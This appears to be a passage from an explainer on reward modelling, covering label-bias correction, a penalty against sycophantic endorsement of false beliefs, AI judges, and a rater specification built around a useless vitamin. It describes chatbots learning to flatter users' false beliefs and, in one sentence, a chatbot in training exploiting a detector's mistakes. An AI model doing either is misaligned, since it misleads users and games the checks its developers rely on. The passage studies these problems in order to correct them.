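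In their main test, they trained a reward model on a public set of preferences, kept 1% of the human labels, and simulated machine labels for the rest by flipping the human label 20% of the time. Their method predicted held-out human choices with 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for a method that always applies the full correction and 64% for the human labels alone. But random flips don't systematically favor one kind of answer, so the test provides little evidence about bias.

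They therefore also used labels from smaller reward models, which had real biases, such as favoring long answers. With 5% of the human labels, accuracy was 76% when the reward model's labels matched human labels 82% of the time, and 78% when they matched only 74% of the time. Labels from a model with a randomly initialized scorer, which matched human labels half the time, still raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Labels at chance level carry no information about what people prefer, so something else in the training must have produced that gain, and it may have contributed to the others.

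### Penalizing agreement with false beliefs

Sycophancy is a narrower target for correction because the direction of the bias is known. Shapira and colleagues measure it using only pairs in which one answer endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. They average the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer across these pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the average is positive exactly when the reward model scores endorsing answers higher on average.

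Counting wins can be misleading about which kind of answer the reward model will favor. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the endorsing answer in nine pairs out of ten, and only 2% do in the tenth, perhaps because it would lead someone to take a dangerous dose. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine pairs and −3.89 for the tenth, so the average is −0.21. The reward model will favor correction on average, although endorsement won nine of the ten pairs.

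Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty c from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

c = λ × ln(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ is the average of e^(reward/λ) over the starting model's endorsing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If the calculated penalty is negative, it is set to zero. Suppose the endorsing answers have rewards of 0 and 1 equally often, and every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5. The average rewards are equal, but training favors the endorsing answers with a reward of 1. The penalty needed to offset this is 0.12 at λ = 1 and 0.43 at λ = 0.1.

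Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to the trained chatbot that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but it doesn't reduce sycophancy below the starting model's level. If the starting model endorsed a false belief 40% of the time and the penalty applies, the finished model will too, whereas informed raters would presumably want a much lower rate. The developer also needs a detector that can identify false beliefs and recognize when the chatbot endorses them, including through selective emphasis. A chatbot in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

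The researchers' experiments tested the diagnosis, but they did not train a chatbot with the penalty. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence that a tilt in the reward predicts the chatbot's behavior, but it doesn't show how much of the tilt came from raters.

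Some of the tilt may come from people who rate answers to their own prompts, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. Suppose 30% of the public believe the vitamin works, believers choose the endorsing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. If the believers who ask about the vitamin also rate the answers, the reward difference is +1.39 in favor of endorsement. With raters drawn from the public, endorsement gets 38%, and the difference is −0.49. (The numbers are invented.)

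A developer could test this conjecture cheaply by having both the people who wrote the prompts and other people rate the same pairs of answers. If it is right, thumbs-up ratings from a chatbot's own users are especially risky for factual questions. Separate raters would not remove all of the bias, since people may also favor an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder.

### AI judges in place of disinterested raters

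An AI judge is a model that compares answers in place of a person. It earns no commission on vitamins, can read every trial report, and doesn't get tired. As in Constitutional AI, a developer guides it with written principles, such as "Choose the answer whose health claims the attached trials support, and give no weight to who profits." The judge receives these principles with the question and the two answers, and returns a choice or a probability. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this kind of feedback, because rules don't have to repeat the raters' biases.

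But the AI judge may already have learned those biases. Horter and colleagues cite research showing that models pick up human cognitive biases from the text and ratings they train on. Frankel and colleagues cite other work in which AI judges favored long answers and sycophantic ones. A principle against profit would not correct either preference, and an AI judge that favors flattery would reintroduce the problem the developer was using it to avoid.

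AI judges can also favor an answer because of its position. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, showed two small models the same pairs of answers in both orders and asked for the probability that one answer was better. One model gave consistent verdicts for only 50% of the pairs, and the other for 73%. Stronger judges may do better, and developers can easily correct for this bias by averaging the results from the two orders. If a judge gives B an 80% chance of being better when B comes second and 60% when it comes first, the developer can use 70%. A bias toward length is harder to remove, because changing the order doesn't change an answer's length.

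Several judges might catch one another's errors by discussing their ratings. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rate 100 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, half of them accepted for oral presentation and half rejected. The models first rated each paper separately, then discussed it in short messages until they agreed on a score. The agreed scores were modestly closer to the conference's decisions than the averages of their first ratings. Discussion did not improve the scores of groups of three copies of one model.

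The best model in a mixed group could still outperform the group's consensus. On the papers, averaging the separate ratings of Anthropic's model gave better results than the mixed groups' consensus, while Google's model beat the consensus in estimating the number of disks in a jar. A developer would not know in advance which model to trust, which is a reason to use a mixed group.

In the vitamin example, discussion could help if one model notices a flaw in a trial that the others missed. It would not help with a prejudice that all the models learned from similar text. The study's scoring method can't reveal such prejudices either, because it compared the models with human decisions, so a bias they shared with the reviewers would have counted as accuracy. Consensus is also the wrong goal for a question like how bluntly to give a prognosis. If informed raters would split 60–40, models that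 talk until they agree hide the split that the developer wanted to measure.

### Predicting real raters and ideal ones

Li and colleagues do try to preserve the split. They train a judge to predict what share of a population would prefer B, using one label at a time. The judge states a probability p, and training rewards it with

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 if not. Suppose 70% of raters choose B. A judge that always states 70% earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.75 for stating 50% and 0.70 for stating 100%. The true share earns the most, so the judge can learn it even though no single label contains it.

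For the same number of labels, training on 50,000 comparisons with one label each gave better predictions than training on 5,000 with ten labels each, though the training methods also differed. Nearly all of the "raters" were another AI model voting under randomly chosen personas. The one test against people used about 1,000 pairs, each rated by three experts. The best-known version of the judge, a small model trained with the formula above, matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Because that test measured only agreement with the majority, it doesn't show that the judge can predict how real people's ratings divide.

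In the original vitamin example, a judge that perfectly predicted the real raters, including the sellers, would give B 70%. Training it on the idealized judgment requires a different target y, which nobody has ever recorded. One judge might estimate that 20% of raters would choose B if they were informed and impartial, while another might estimate 50%, and ordinary labels can't show which is closer. A judge prompted to imagine ideal raters may also just output its own choice.

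The nearest substitute is a new group of people who have read the trials and have no stake. If 25% of them choose B, a prediction of 20% scores 0.81 and a prediction of 70% scores 0.61, so the developer can rank the judges. This tests how well a judge predicts people's choices after one particular briefing. That is close enough for the vitamin, because the choice of briefing should matter little. For the prognosis, where the order of two facts could change the answers of 60 raters in 100, a high score would mainly show that the judge had learned the effects of the briefing.

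### A specification for the vitamin comparison

A developer who wants to train on the idealized judgment should define that judgment in writing before looking at the labels. For the vitamin, the specification could read as follows.

| Part | What the developer specifies | Is it a value judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which answer better helps someone decide whether to take this vitamin? | Yes. It puts the user's decision ahead of comfort or enjoyment. |
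| Facts supplied | The size, doses and results of every known trial, with customer reports and an explanation of why trials are better evidence | Partly. The results are facts, but someone must decide which health outcomes matter and how much evidence is enough. |
| Stakes excluded | Raters who make or sell supplements, or own shares in a supplement company; brand names are hidden | Yes. Someone must decide how small a stake is harmless, such as a pension fund's holdings. |
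| Whose interests count | Everyone the answer may affect, equally, except that income from misleading customers doesn't count | Yes. The exception settles the matter against the seller. |
| Impartial in what respect | Each person's chance to decide on accurate information | Yes. This fills the other of Gert's two blanks. |
| Combining verdicts | One vote for each eligible rater, with no extra weight for pharmacologists | Yes, unless the votes are only evidence about a fact. Then the weights should follow the raters' accuracy. |
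| Treatment of old labels | Keep the originals, correct a copy using a random sample of careful verdicts, and publish the rule | Partly. The size of the error is a fact, but publishing the rule is a choice about who may challenge the correction. |
| Tolerance for error | How far the reward model may differ from careful raters before the developer withdraws it | Yes. It depends on how bad it is to mislead a user in either direction. |

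To test the specification, the developer could check for order effects by having half of 800 eligible raters read the trial results first and the other half read the customer reports first. Suppose 19% of the first group and 21% of the second choose B. A gap of more than about six points would be unlikely to arise by chance, so a two-point gap gives no sign that the order matters. Across both groups, 20% choose B, which gives a reward difference of −1.39, with a plausible range of about −1.57 to −1.22.

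Next, the developer would correct the old labels for answers about other supplements, train the reward model, and compare its predictions with careful raters' verdicts on supplements it was not trained on. This test should include some supplements that work. Vitamin C cures scurvy, for example, so a confident answer that says so should score higher than one that claims trials found no benefit. A reward model that gets the useless vitamin right but fails this test has learned to penalize claims that supplements work, regardless of the evidence.
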